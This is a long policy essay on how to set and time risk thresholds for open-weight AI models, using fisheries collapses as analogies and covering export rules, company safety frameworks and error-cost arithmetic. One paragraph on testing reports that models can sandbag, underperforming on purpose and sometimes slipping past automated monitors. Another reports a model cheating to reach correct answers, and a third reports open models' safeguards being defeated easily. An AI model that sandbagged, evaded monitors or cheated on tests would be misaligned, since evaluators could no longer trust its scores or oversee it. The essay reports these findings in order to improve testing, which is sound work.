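Tse and colleagues argue that testers should estimate the highest capability a well-resourced user could get from an open model's weights, because users can retrain the model and add tools. An open model would then cross a danger threshold at a lower as-released score than a closed one. If the dangerous level on a test is 50 percent and modification typically adds 10 points, the threshold for an unmodified open model should be 40 percent.

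Ten points is a realistic estimate of how much a better testing setup can raise a model's score. AISI spent two weeks improving the tools and instructions around one leading model, without changing its weights, and raised its score on a set of hacking tasks by almost ten points. Its best setup could also reach a given score with 13 percent of the tokens. Testers who skip this work under-elicit the model, meaning they fail to bring out abilities it already has. Wording also affects results, as GLM-5.2 scored 5 to 10 percent lower on mathematics when CAISI left out the instructions that Z.ai recommends.

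When CAISI compared GLM-5.2 with closed models, it removed safeguards unevenly, turning off the outer filters on the American models but leaving every model's trained refusals in place. GLM-5.2 refused none of ten tasks that involved building attacks, so leaving its refusals in place probably made little difference to its hacking score. It refused more often in biology, and CAISI says those results are only a lower bound on how easily people could misuse the model.

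A model might also recognize a test and deliberately do badly, which researchers call sandbagging. AISI found that models could do this when told to, sometimes subtly enough to escape automated monitors, but as of its *Frontier AI Trends Report* it had not caught one doing it unprompted. Its detection methods worked less well on a larger model with a more complex task, and less well on models trained to imitate weaker ones than on models told to underperform. A developer that wanted to stay under a threshold could use that kind of training, so testers should work from the weights and try retraining the model to see whether a hidden ability returns.

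Scores can also be too high. *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports on an outside evaluation by the company Irregular, in which the model broke instructions while reaching some correct answers. Willingness to cheat may be dangerous in itself, but it isn't the skill the test was meant to measure. Someone has to review how the model reached its answers before a score can block a release.

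### Biology and chemistry

Expert tests in biology and chemistry compare a model's answers with those of specialists. AISI wrote two private sets of more than 280 open questions each. People with doctorates or equivalent experience scored 38 percent on biology and 48 percent on chemistry. By 2025 the best models scored up to 60 percent higher than the experts, and almost 90 percent higher on questions about troubleshooting experiments. Every leading model AISI was then testing beat the experts on the troubleshooting questions.

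OpenAI used a different test before it released gpt-oss-120b in August 2025. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (2026) reports that the open model came within 1.2 percentage points of OpenAI's best closed one on practical biology knowledge. Open models from DeepSeek and Moonshot did about as well. The best models were within five points of OpenAI's estimate for human experts, whereas in AISI's tests models were far ahead of experts. A threshold of "expert level" could therefore mean different things depending on which experts answered which questions. If OpenAI's test is a fair guide, closed models had almost no lead left over open ones in this area by the summer of 2025.

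A human-uplift study measures how much a model helps a person, which is closer to what a government wants to know. In one AISI study, people without a scientific background wrote plans for a virology procedure, some with a leading AI model and some with only the internet. The odds of writing a feasible plan were 4.7 times higher with the model (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). The practical difference depends on how many people succeed without the model. If 10 percent of the internet group had written a feasible plan, about 34 percent of the model group would have done so, with an interval of 24 to 47 percent. Karnofsky's tripwire, a 10 percent chance of success with a real weapon, requires an absolute success rate like this for a much longer and harder task.

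Writing a plan is also only part of the work. AISI reports that novices with access to a model have succeeded at difficult laboratory tasks, and that those who consulted it more did better. The extra consultation may have helped, or keener participants may have both asked more questions and done better. In the same report, models could do many parts of one multi-step design task but still struggled to complete it on their own.

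A program can usually check the result of a hacking test, such as whether the attack gained access. But in biology, AISI has AI models grade each written plan from 1 to 10 against a list of requirements, and confirms only selected plans in a laboratory. Trials with volunteers are slow, and developers may have replaced the model by the time the results come out. Question sets are quick to run, but models now beat experts on so many of them that a high score is no longer enough to tell a dangerous model from an ordinary one.

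### Safeguards, cost, downloads and misuse

AISI measures safeguards by the time its experts need to defeat them. For two closed systems released six months apart, that time rose from 10 minutes to more than 7 hours. Open models' safeguards have improved much less, and AISI defeated them very quickly. Fasano and colleagues got past GLM-5.3's safeguards between 64 and 100 percent of the time with simple techniques. Because practically every open model fails, a threshold on safeguard durability would currently restrict harmless models as well as dangerous ones. Measuring durability would be more useful for relaxing a restriction, if a developer could show that dangerous knowledge stayed out of a model after independent experts had tried hard to put it back.

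Cost helps show who could use a capability. *Open-weight AI models can exploit the patch gap* (Lee, 2026) reports that GLM-5.3 turned public Firefox security fixes that had not yet reached users into working attacks, for roughly $1,000 each. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an earlier finding that models small enough for consumer hardware match the best models within a year. However, cost comparisons depend heavily on which model is used for comparison. DeepSeek V4-Pro was about 45 times cheaper than Opus 4.5 in AISI's tests, but when CAISI compared it with a small American model of similar ability, it ranged from 53 percent cheaper to 41 percent more expensive.

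Download counts from hosting sites are an unreliable measure of how many people use a model, because one company may download it thousands of times automatically and one copy can serve many users. A popular model is also not necessarily dangerous, and a serious attack might need only one capable group. The counts do help estimate how many people would lose something if later versions stayed closed.

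Recorded misuse is the most direct evidence, but it arrives last. In August 2026, Axios reported that researchers had found open-source AI agents used in an automated attack on Taiwan's government. In October, a wave of critical software flaws was disclosed. Lambert (2026), in *Was I wrong about open models & cyber risks?*, calls this the moment when the cyber risks of AI began to materialize. But a flaw can be disclosed without having been used in an attack, and often it was defenders who found it. A count of such events also doesn't show whether open or closed models were involved.

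Beneficial uses of open models should also be recorded. *Who Does Withholding Delay?* reports that when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July, commercial models refused to analyze the live attack, so Hugging Face used its own copy of GLM-5.2.

### Soft and hard triggers

A strong result on a closed model should be a soft trigger. It shows that a capability exists and that open models may soon have it, which justifies preparing tests and warning defenders, but it does not prove that any particular open model has the capability. Governments can use training compute to decide which developers must report to them. A sharp fall in the cost of use, rapid adoption or a confirmed attack can each justify an early review.

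The open-closed gap should also stay a soft threshold, because it can shrink for reasons unrelated to danger. If closed developers stopped improving for six months, open models could catch up without becoming any more dangerous than the closed models already in use. The gap is better used to decide how often to review the other thresholds.

The best candidate for a hard trigger is a test of the particular open model before its weights are public. Independent testers should run it on private tasks, make a serious attempt to modify the model, and check for cheating and deliberate failure. This looks feasible now for hacking, since two government bodies can already run such tests and have reached similar results. Testers will need to replace the tasks regularly, because the best closed models can already complete most of "The Last Ones."

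In biology and chemistry, a test score alone should not yet block a release. A hard rule could still bar developers from publishing a frontier model's weights until specialists have tested a modified version and reported their findings.

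## How can a moving baseline stop a trigger from firing?

Testers need a baseline to tell whether a result shows a change in risk. If the baseline rises along with the risk, the measured change stays small and the trigger never fires. The problem at Pinedale was a baseline chosen after the deer had already declined. A baseline can also keep moving after everyone has agreed to a plan, which fisheries scientists have worried about for thirty years.

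### Shifting baseline syndrome

The fisheries biologist Daniel Pauly named the problem "shifting baseline syndrome" in a one-page essay in 1995. He argued that each generation of scientists treats the fish stocks at the start of its career as normal and measures later losses against them. The next generation starts with smaller stocks and treats those as normal. A decline that takes longer than a career therefore goes unnoticed, and targets for recovery end up too low. One of his examples was a colleague's grandfather, who fished for mackerel between Denmark and Sweden in the 1920s and was annoyed by the bluefin tuna that got tangled in his nets.

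Researchers have since tested the idea by asking people of different ages about the same waters. *Local Ecological Knowledge and Scientific Data Reveal Overexploitation by Multigear Artisanal Fisheries* covers Arraial do Cabo, in Brazil. Among older fishermen who worked with beach nets, 73 percent said boats had overexploited one shark species, while beginners thought it was naturally rare. Fish that people there once used only as bait are now among the main catches.

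*Global synthesis indicates widespread occurrence of shifting baseline syndrome* found the same pattern in many places, but its size varied a lot. In one Italian study, the youngest fishers listed over 80 percent fewer depleted seabed species than the oldest. In a few other studies, the generations hardly differed. Most of this evidence depends on memory, and older people may remember the past as richer than it was.

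*Shifting headlines* used media reports of very large fish instead, and found no strong evidence that what counts as a newsworthy fish had changed over time. One possible reason is that boats now travel farther and search better, so they still find the few very large fish that remain. Another is that journalists compare a catch with written records rather than their own experience. If the second explanation is right, writing a baseline down offers some protection against it shifting.

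### When managers lower the target

Managers can also change a baseline that has been written down. In 2008 federal scientists set a target of 27,400 tonnes of spawning fish for yellowtail flounder off southern New England. Their 2012 assessment put the stock at about 3,900 tonnes, a seventh of that target, and offered two possible new targets. The full historical record of young fish gave a target of about 22,600 tonnes, which meant the stock was badly depleted. The years since 1990, when few young fish had survived, gave a target of about 3,000 tonnes, which meant the stock had recovered. Reviewers leaned toward the lower target, and the government declared the stock rebuilt.

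A good argument for that decision is that yellowtail flounder prefer cold water, and the sea off southern New England has warmed. If those waters can no longer support 27,400 tonnes, the old target would restrict fishing indefinitely for a recovery that can't happen. But the years with few young fish were also years with few parents, so dropping the earlier record may have meant treating the effect of overfishing as a change in the sea. The lower target also suited the fishing industry, because the stock no longer had to be rebuilt.

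Scientists can tell these explanations apart in several ways. They can check how many young fish survive per tonne of spawning adults. If survival was poor even when adults were plentiful, a shortage of parents is not the cause. They can check whether temperature changes predict the bad years, including years they did not use to find the link. They can also check whether lightly fished species nearby declined at the same time. In a 2015 paper subtitled "Are we letting managers off the hook?", Neil Klaer and colleagues proposed that scientists weigh such evidence formally before accepting that a stock has become less productive.

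By 2015 the estimated stock of yellowtail flounder had fallen to about 500 tonnes. The decline is consistent with both explanations, since worsening ocean conditions and excessive fishing would each shrink the stock. By then scientists had lowered the target again, to just under 2,000 tonnes.

### Ten small steps

Marginal risk can hide a long rise in the same way. Suppose a rule blocks any open-weight model that adds 10 percent or more to the risk from the last one. Ten developers then release models that each add 5 percent. None of them crosses the threshold, but the total after ten releases is

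1.05^10 ≈ 1.63,

which is 63 percent above the starting point. If each release added 9 percent, the total would more than double and the rule would still never fire. A developer could also split one large improvement into parts. Four steps of 5 percent add up to nearly 22 percent.

The percentages are invented, because nobody can measure the risk of misuse that finely. But developers often make small releases close together. For example, Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 about two months after it released GLM-5.2.

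A developer can honestly compare its model with those already available. On OpenAI's biology test, gpt-oss-120b added almost nothing to what people could already download. The developers of the other leading open models could have said the same about their own models, even though all the models were near expert level.

The best closed models are a moving baseline too. Under Tse and colleagues' proposal, open models that exceed the best closed models would get the most intensive testing, an outside audit and continuous monitoring. Open models level with the best closed ones would get standard tests, and those well below would get a simplified evaluation. This is a sensible way to use a small number of testers, but if closed models improve quickly, an open model that would have needed an audit in April might need only the simplified evaluation by December, even though its abilities haven't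 changed.

The case for using marginal risk is still strong. In the example above, blocking the tenth release would prevent the last 5 percent and leave the rest of the increase in place. If the tenth model added no risk, blocking it would only do harm, because attackers would use the ninth while researchers and businesses lost a useful model. It would also penalize one developer for what nine others had done.

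Marginal risk is a reasonable basis for deciding whether to block one model, but a poor way to judge whether a policy is keeping total risk down.

### The AI Diffusion Rule

The US government once wrote a moving baseline into law, in the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 (formally the *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion*). The Bureau of Industry and Security, the part of the Commerce Department that runs export controls, issued the rule. Most of it was about AI chips, but it also required a license to export the weights of closed models trained with 10^26 operations or more.

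The bureau chose that number because weaker models were already stored all over the world and foreign suppliers offered them too. Government experts expected the next generation of models to make it significantly easier to develop weapons and carry out cyberattacks. The bureau would refuse licenses for most destinations by default. Companies based in the United States or one of 18 favored partners, such as Japan and the United Kingdom, could use an exception if they stored the weights securely and outside China and other arms-embargoed countries.

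The rule exempted open weights. The bureau knew of no open model above 10^26 operations and judged that "for now" the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks. It cited NTIA's 2024 report and promised that the government would keep monitoring. An American company could therefore publish its weights worldwide without a license, even though it might need one to send them to a single customer in Brazil. The rule's security guidelines for data centers, which appear in AGORA's *AI Diffusion Rule (US BIS)* (2025), also stated that they did not prevent "intentional publication of model weights, data, or code."

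A second exclusion made the control on closed models depend on progress in open ones. In its explanation of the rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security said it would not require a license for closed models "less powerful than the most powerful open-weight model". Anyone with bad intentions could download the better open model, so they would have no reason to steal the weaker closed one.

Under the legal text, however, officials would count training operations instead of comparing the two models' abilities. They would estimate how many operations the most efficient published methods would need to match the best open model, and a closed model trained with fewer would be exempt from the control. The estimate would never go down when methods improved, which the bureau said would give exporters certainty.

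In some cases this would have kept a control that was pointless by the bureau's own reasoning. The closed Grok 4, for example, scored about the same as the open Kimi K2.5 on Epoch AI's index but took an estimated 5 × 10^26 operations to train. If published methods could match Kimi K2.5 with roughly as much compute as Moonshot used, the exclusion would have covered only closed models below about 6 × 10^24 operations, which were already far below the main threshold. Grok 4 would have stayed under control even though anyone could download a similarly capable model.

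In other cases the text would have been too loose. Suppose officials estimated that matching the best open model took 3 × 10^26 operations, and a new method then made training twice as efficient. A closed model trained with 2 × 10^26 operations would then match one that previously needed 4 × 10^26. It would be stronger than the open model but need no license, because the estimate could not fall below 3 × 10^26.

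The rule also let people add a limited amount of training to an open model without making the result subject to control. The bureau's explanation put this allowance at 2 × 10^25 operations, or 25 percent of the number in the second exclusion if that was higher. The control list entry, which was binding, gave the figure as 2.5 × 10^25.

The larger gap was that the rule could not tighten policy on open weights. A powerful open release from any country could loosen the American control on closed models, yet no level of capability would have triggered a review of open releases. That was defensible in January 2025, when open models were further behind. But the bureau had set a number for closed models and only promised to monitor open ones.

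The Diffusion Rule took effect on January 13, 2025, and companies had until May 15 to comply. On May 13 the Commerce Department announced that it would not enforce the rule and planned to rescind it. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, found in *U.S. Department of Commerce, Bureau of Industry and Security* (2026) that the rule was still legally in effect a year later. It also concluded that the decision not to enforce the rule was itself a rule, which the department should have submitted to Congress. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) reports that the bureau formally removed most of the Diffusion Rule, including the control on weights, on November 19, 2026. By then the control had been law for 22 months without being enforced.

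### Clauses about rivals

Some AI companies have written a similar exception into their own safety policies. Under OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework*, the company does not deploy a model that reaches the High level of dangerous capability until it has sufficiently reduced the risks. But *Updating our Preparedness Framework*, from April 2025, says OpenAI may adjust its requirements if another leading developer releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards.

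OpenAI attached four conditions. It would first confirm that the risk landscape had really changed. It would also publicly acknowledge the adjustment, assess that the adjustment did not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its safeguards more protective than the rival's. OpenAI has since published its *Frontier Governance Framework* to explain how its practices meet Californian and EU law, and it says there that the Preparedness Framework "remains the foundation" of its approach.

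The public acknowledgement is valuable because outsiders would at least know that the standard had changed. The other conditions are weaker. The condition that an adjustment not meaningfully increase overall risk concerns marginal risk, so several companies could each meet it while total risk rose. Staying more protective than a rival is also easy if the rival publishes weights whose safeguards anyone can remove. OpenAI's leadership decides whether to accept its safety group's advice, with oversight from a board committee, so no outsider has to agree that the conditions are met. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critical review, objects more broadly that the framework is too vague about the required level of assurance to be much of a commitment.

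Other companies have used the same reasoning. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy of October 2024 allowed the company to lower its required safeguards if another developer passed a capability threshold without equivalent ones. Anthropic would then acknowledge the overall risk and press the US government to regulate. Meta's Frontier AI Framework of February 2025 put the comparison into the threshold itself, so that a model reached the most serious level only if it would "uniquely enable" a catastrophic scenario. Once one downloadable model can do that, a second probably couldn't qualify.

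These clauses address a real problem, because a careful company that holds back while a careless one sells the same capability may lose customers without making anyone safer. But if every company has such a clause, the least careful developer sets the standard for all. A single open-weight release can be enough to lower that standard, and the developer can't restore it by withdrawing the model later.

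### Why compute thresholds loosen over time

With marginal risk, the baseline moves while the threshold stays the same. Training compute has the reverse problem, because developers can get more capability from the same number of operations as methods improve. A new model trained with less compute than the threshold can then be as dangerous as an older one trained with far more.

Epoch AI estimated in 2024 that the compute needed to reach a given level of language-model performance had been halving about every eight months. If that continued, a threshold meant to catch the same capability after *t* months would have to be

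C(t) = C(0) × 2^(−t/8).

After two years, a threshold of 10^26 operations would need to fall by a factor of eight, to 1.25 × 10^25. Estimates of the time for each halving range from 5 to 14 months, so the right factor after two years could be anything from about 3 to 28. An automatic schedule based on the middle figure could easily be wrong, but leaving the threshold unchanged would almost certainly be wrong too.

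Falling computing prices have the opposite effect, because more developers can afford to cross a fixed threshold, including the EU's, with models that are quite ordinary by then. The same threshold can therefore cover more harmless models while missing more of the dangerous ones.

The Bureau of Industry and Security dealt with part of this by counting compute broadly. Its total included fine-tuning as well as the main training run. If more than 10 percent of the training used unpublished data generated by another model, the developer had to count the operations used to generate that data. If the other model was closed, its training counted too. This would make it harder to hide compute by learning from a larger model's answers, but it would not account for better methods. The bureau called compute only "a reasonable proxy" for performance and said it would consider better measures when they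 became available.

### How to keep a baseline in place

Officials have four main ways to stop a baseline from drifting, and each leaves a different problem.

| Remedy | What it catches | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen baseline: compare every model with what was available on a named date | A long series of small increases | The date may be badly chosen, and the comparison becomes less relevant |
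| Absolute capability level: act when a model lets people do a specified dangerous thing | A dangerous model, however many others resemble it | It is hard to measure and may block a model that adds nothing |
| Cumulative test beside the marginal one | Small increases as well as a large single jump | The last developer may pay for earlier releases |
| Separate, published decision for any change to the baseline | Quiet relaxation | It is slow, and officials can still make a bad decision |

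A frozen baseline is easier to keep for AI than for fish. Nobody can go back and count the tuna of the 1920s, but a testing body can store an open model's weights and run it again on next year's tests. It should use open models because a closed one may become unavailable when its developer retires it. The baseline should also include the tools and defenses in use when it was set, since a model may become less dangerous as the software it could attack becomes more secure.

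An absolute threshold is the better choice for a hard trigger, because a rival's release does not change it. Karnofsky gives the example of a novice having more than a 10 percent chance of making a catastrophic weapon. But once a downloadable model has passed it, blocking similar models would add little safety, and officials would need a way to retire or replace the threshold.

A cumulative test would give an earlier warning. If the threshold were 25 percent above the frozen baseline, the fifth in a series of ten 5 percent increases would set it off, bringing the total to about 28 percent. Blocking that release would prevent only the latest increase, so the cumulative test is better suited to a soft trigger that reopens the policy for review before the next five models arrive. The marginal test can then help decide how to handle each of those models.

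The officials should decide whether to change the baseline separately, when no pending release depends on the outcome. They should publish their evidence for the change, such as tests showing that people can already get the same help from an existing model, and keep reporting results against the old baseline. The yellowtail flounder stock of 2015 was at about a quarter of its latest target, but at 2 percent of the target from 2008.

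## How early must a threshold be set?

A trigger with a sound baseline can still fire too late to help. One example is northern cod, which people had fished off Newfoundland and Labrador for about 500 years. The Canadian government closed the fishery on July 2, 1992. Hutchings (2022) reports in *Tensions in the communication of science advice on fish and fisheries* that the stock had shrunk by as much as 95 percent since the early 1960s. The closure ended 30,000 to 40,000 jobs, about a tenth of the working population.

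### Two measures of one stock

In 1968 fishing fleets, most of them foreign, caught about 800,000 tonnes of northern cod, and the stock then fell steeply. Canada took control of the waters out to 200 nautical miles in 1977 and aimed to limit the catch to about a fifth of the fishable stock each year. Government scientists tracked the recovery with two indicators. One was the commercial catch rate, the amount of cod that trawlers caught for a given amount of fishing. The other was a research survey, in which scientists towed a net at randomly chosen places, whether or not anyone expected to find cod there.

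*Sudden Changes in the Perception of Stock Size and Reference Catch Levels*, by Baird, Bishop and Murphy, describes these assessments from inside the fisheries department. The commercial catch rate more than tripled between 1978 and 1985, but the survey always indicated a smaller stock than the catch rate did. The scientists usually picked a figure about midway between the two, although they had no good reason to trust both equally.

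In 1986 the cod survey result jumped. The scientists already doubted the low results of the previous two years, because unusually cold water might have kept cod away from the net. They therefore believed the high figure, which turned out to be wrong. A later assessment put the 1986 stock at about 60 percent of what they had estimated in 1987.

The commercial catch rate had risen partly because the trawlers were getting better at finding and catching fish. The cod's behavior also made the rate a worse guide to the size of the stock. In *Spatial and temporal variation in the density of northern cod*, Hutchings (1996) sorted survey tows by how much cod each caught. Between 1981 and 1992, the share with less than 100 kilograms rose from 76 to 97 percent, and the share with 100 to 500 kilograms fell from 22 to 2 percent. But the share with more than 500 kilograms stayed at about 1.5 percent until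 1992. A captain who knew where to find those few dense patches would have noticed little change. Hutchings suggests that fish from the thinning areas kept refilling the patches, so boats took a growing share of the stock while their catches held up.

Inshore fishermen, who set traps and nets near the coast, could not follow the fish in this way. *Temporal changes in harvesting dynamics* found that their catch rates fell between 1980 and 1991, while effort and unreported catches rose. In *Independent Review of the State of the Northern Cod Stock*, Harris (1990) thought the inshore fishermen's growing skepticism might have served as a warning if scientists had been less committed to the idea that their strategy was working.

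Researchers still disagree about how much the catch rates mattered. In *Did over-reliance on commercial catch rate data precipitate the collapse*, Shelton (2005) re-estimated the stock from the survey alone. The commercial data had inflated the estimates in some years, but Shelton found no evidence that the scientists' assumption about how catch rates track stock size contributed significantly to the collapse.

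### From warning to closure

Even if Shelton is right, the government was slow to act on the corrected estimate. The scientists realized in autumn 1988 that they had overestimated the stock, and a fuller assessment confirmed it early in 1989. Fishing at the intended rate would have limited the 1989 catch to 125,000 tonnes. The government set the limit at 235,000 tonnes, which the scientists projected would keep the stock at about the same size for a year.

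In February 1990 Harris's panel reported that the fishing rate since 1977 had been at least double the intended one. The panel wanted the government to cut the rate immediately, and later to lower it from roughly a third of the fish each year to less than a fifth. It saw no immediate threat to the stock's survival. The closure came more than three and a half years after the autumn 1988 assessment.

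The minister announced a two-year closure, with a graph forecasting that the spawning stock would grow about tenfold by 1994. Hutchings recounts that officials and scientists strongly criticized the forecast at a meeting, where they learned it was too late to change because the minister already had the graph. VOCM's *DFO says Northern Cod in ‘Healthy Zone,’ Quotas Increased in 2J-3KL* (2026) reports that the department declared the stock healthy in June 2026, 34 years after the closure.

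### Did the sea change?

The government's 1992 announcement mainly blamed ecological factors. Rose, deYoung and colleagues (2000), in *Distribution shifts and overfishing the northern cod (Gadus morhua)*, argue more carefully that the environment contributed. They accept that decades of overfishing had reduced the stock, but argue that cold water and the southward retreat of capelin, a small fish that cod eat, helped drive the remaining cod south, where Canadian and foreign boats could reach them more easily. About 450,000 tonnes of cod appeared in the south in the early 1990s, at four times the densities of the 1980s. These fish had similar numbers of vertebrae to northern cod and a similar ability to produce natural antifreeze.

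Hutchings doubts that cold water alone did much harm to northern cod. In 1991 the sea surface near St. John's was unusually cold compared with the previous half-century, but the water at 50 meters and below was not. The cod had also lived through longer cold periods before the early twentieth century without any apparent collapse. But a small stock is more vulnerable to a bad year, so overfishing may have made the cold more harmful.

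Other tests also suggest fishing was the main cause. *Hypotheses for the decline of cod in the North Atlantic* (1996) found that the fishing rate rose as cod populations collapsed. In *Why do fish stocks collapse?*, Myers, Hutchings and Barrowman found no shortage of young fish before six Canadian stocks collapsed, and their test would almost certainly have detected an overall fall of 20 percent in the number of young fish. Baird and colleagues listed 1983 and 1984 among the worst years for young northern cod in a 28-year record, but a test across six stocks could miss two bad years in one stock.

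Some government scientists had concluded that more cod were dying of natural causes. Myers and Cadigan (1994), in *Was an increase in natural mortality responsible for the collapse*, point out that this conclusion came from an analysis that treated the survey's errors for different ages of fish as independent. In 1986 the survey overestimated every age at once, so the errors were clearly not independent.

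Whether the cod moved south or boats fished out the north first, a trigger based on the places where boats still caught plenty of fish would have given no warning. Rose and colleagues found that even the scientific survey figures rose in the south while the stock as a whole declined.

### The timing condition

Lawrence, Bell and colleagues, in *Supporting decision making through adaptive tools in a changing climate*, advise New Zealand councils on planning for floods and rising seas. They start with the outcome a community wants to avoid and work backward. The trigger must come early enough to leave time to plan and carry out the full response before that outcome occurs, including consultation, funding, permits and construction. Adding sand to a beach may take a few years, while moving people off a flood plain may take decades, so relocation needs a much earlier trigger.

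For open-weight models, the condition is:

warning time > time to measure + time to decide + time to put the response into force

Suppose officials need six months to act: one to test for a dangerous ability, two to decide what to do and three to put a restriction into force. If they start when an open model shows the ability, its weights will have been public for six months before the restriction begins. If they start when a closed model shows it, and open models trail closed ones by four months, an open model with the ability will still arrive two months before the restriction.

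The same process would have barely fit within the six-to-ten-month gap that AISI measured for hacking through most of 2025. An unchanged rule can therefore stop working when the gap narrows. If testers got a closed model 30 days before release, as the American framework allows, they would be one month late instead of two.

Officials can close the remaining shortfall by preparing the response beforehand. If they have already agreed on what a positive result means, written the restriction and settled who signs it, the decision might take two weeks and imposing the restriction another two. With a month of testing, the total is two months, which leaves two months to spare. Most of this preparation takes only officials' time and restricts nobody.

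Officials could also set the threshold lower. Suppose a score of 60 on some test marks the dangerous level and the best closed models gain 3 points a month. To make up the missing two months, officials would have to act at 54. If the gap shrank to two months, they would have four months to make up and would have to act at 48.

This calculation is valid only if progress is steady, and it is often uneven. A jump in ability like those of April 2026 could take closed models from below 48 to above 60 in one release. A lower threshold would give no extra time in that case, but a prepared response would still work. A lower threshold would also apply to more models that never become dangerous.

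### Why incident counts mislead

Waiting for a recorded attack fails the timing condition, but people may still take a clean record as evidence that the risk is low. Suppose nobody has recorded a serious attack involving an open-weight model in 24 months. If such attacks happen independently at an average rate of λ a year, the chance of seeing none in T years is exp(−λT). The highest rate that is still compatible with a clean record, at 95 percent confidence, is the one that makes this chance 5 percent:

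exp(−λT) = 0.05, so λ ≈ 3 ÷ T

By the statistical rule of three, after two years without an attack, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 attacks a year. Ruling out a rate of one attack per decade would take 30 years without an attack.

The calculation also assumes that every attack enters the record. Suppose victims report one attack in five, and investigators can link half of those reports to an open-weight model. Only a tenth of attacks would then be counted, and the upper limit would rise to 15 a year. Nobody knows the real shares, and they may change over time. Better models might help attackers avoid detection, just as unreported catches of northern cod rose in the years before the stock collapsed.

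Tracing an attack to an open-weight model is hard because someone who runs the model on a private computer leaves no record with its developer, whereas the provider of a closed model can search its own logs. Investigators may recover the malicious code, but it may not show which model wrote it, or whether any model did. Public counts may therefore overstate closed models' share of misuse.

A long clean record may also be weak evidence about the newest models, because the formula assumes a constant attack rate. If the most capable open model has been available for only four months, a clean record since its release is compatible with up to nine attacks a year.

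Small counts can also cause false alarms. Lawrence and colleagues warn that one large flood, even the largest on record, does not by itself show that flooding has become more common. Likewise, if the true rate of attacks stayed at two a year, about one year in seven would still have four or more. A single well-investigated attack can prove that a model can cause a certain kind of harm, which is a good reason for an early review, but it is very weak evidence of how often that harm will happen.

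### Setting the threshold from the costs of error

Officials can err by acting too early or too late, so they need a way to compare the two mistakes. Nichols, Eaton and Martin (2014), in *Thresholds for conservation and management*, distinguish the point at which a natural system changes sharply from the point at which a manager should act. The second point depends on the manager's goals, the available actions and the quality of the monitoring.

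Suppose p is the probability that a model is dangerous. A false alarm, which means restricting a harmless model, costs F. A miss, which means letting someone publish a dangerous one, costs M. Restricting the model has an expected cost of (1 − p) × F, and allowing publication has an expected cost of p × M. Restriction is cheaper when

p > F ÷ (F + M).

If a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false alarm, the threshold is a probability of 1 ÷ 51, or about 2 percent. At that threshold, officials should restrict some models that are probably harmless, just as people insure houses that probably won't burn down.

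Now suppose that 5 percent of frontier open-weight models are dangerous. A test flags 80 percent of the dangerous ones (its sensitivity) and wrongly flags 10 percent of the harmless ones (its false-positive rate). Out of 1,000 models, 50 are dangerous and the test flags 40 of them. It also flags 95 of the 950 harmless models. The probability that a flagged model is dangerous is

40 ÷ (40 + 95) ≈ 30 percent.

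Most flagged models are harmless, but 30 percent is still far above the 2 percent threshold, so the formula recommends restricting them all.

The 5 percent starting figure is also above the threshold, so without a test the formula would restrict every frontier open-weight model. The test's main benefit is therefore to let developers publish the 865 models it does not flag. Ten of those, or about 1.2 percent, are dangerous, which is below the threshold. If the test caught fewer than about 66 percent of dangerous models, a pass would no longer bring the risk below the threshold. Sensitivity could easily fall that low if testers fail to bring out a model's full abilities or miss deliberate underperformance.

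### What if the costs are guesses?

Nobody knows whether a miss is 50 times as harmful as a false alarm. A miss might cause no harm, or thousands of deaths. The harm from a false alarm includes lost research and products, which are also hard to count. But officials can check how much the answer depends on the guessed ratio. The table uses the same test and 5 percent starting probability.

| Cost of a miss, compared with a false alarm | Restrict above | Untested model (5%) | Flagged model (30%) | Cleared model (1.2%) |
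|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 33% | Publish | Publish | Publish |
| 10 times | 9% | Publish | Restrict | Publish |
| 50 times | 2% | Restrict | Restrict | Publish |
| 200 times | 0.5% | Restrict | Restrict | Restrict |

If a miss is between about 2.4 and 86 times as bad as a false alarm, the formula restricts models that the test flags and allows those it does not. People who disagree widely about this ratio could therefore agree on what to do with a test result. They would disagree about untested models, where the formula's answer changes at a ratio of 19. Someone who wants to publish a flagged model must either dispute the test or argue that a miss is less than about 2.4 times as bad as a false alarm.

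The decision also depends on the starting probability that a model is dangerous. If only 1 percent of models are dangerous, a flagged model has a 7.5 percent chance of being dangerous, and restricting it makes sense only if a miss does more than about 12 times as much harm as a false alarm. If 20 percent are dangerous, even a cleared model has a 5 percent chance of being dangerous, and under the formula officials would restrict it if a miss did 50 times as much harm as a false alarm. They would then need a better test before they could allow any release.

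For a possible mass-casualty weapon, some people would put the ratio in the thousands. The formula would then restrict nearly every model, which is a reason to use it carefully. It assumes that a restriction prevents all the harm, but attackers may be able to use another model. If a restriction prevents only a fraction e of the harm, the threshold becomes F ÷ (F + eM). With a ratio of 50 and e = 0.1, the threshold rises from 2 percent to about 17 percent, so an untested model could be released but a flagged one could not.

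### What repeated false alarms do

In the example, 95 of the 135 flagged models are harmless, so about seven in ten alarms are false. Officials may find this hard to defend, because a developer can point to a harmless model that the rule held back, but nobody can point to an attack that a correct alarm prevented. After several disputed cases, officials may start to ignore the test or make exceptions.

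False alarms can do a lot of harm if they make officials lose confidence in the rule. If a false alarm counts as 1 unit of harm and a miss as 50, publishing all 1,000 models would cause 2,500 units, restricting them all 950, and following the test 595. If officials lost confidence and acted on only half of the alarms, they would miss 30 dangerous models instead of 10, and the total would rise to about 1,550 units, which is worse than restricting everything. The harm assigned to a false alarm should therefore include the damage it does to the rule.

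A second test can reduce false alarms. Suppose officials use two tests with the same accuracy and independent errors, and restrict only models that both tests flag. False alarms fall from 95 to about 10, but missed models rise from 10 to 18, and the total loss rises to about 910 units. If officials instead restrict models that either test flags, they miss only two, but false alarms nearly double to about 180. The total loss is then about 280 units, provided officials keep acting on the alarms. If a missed model counted as 5 times as bad as a false alarm, instead of 50 times, requiring both flags would produce the lowest total loss of the three policies.

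Real tests are unlikely to have independent errors. If two tests use the same weak setup around a model, both may miss the same ability, much as the 1986 cod survey was wrong about every age of fish at once. The second test should use different tasks and preferably different testers.

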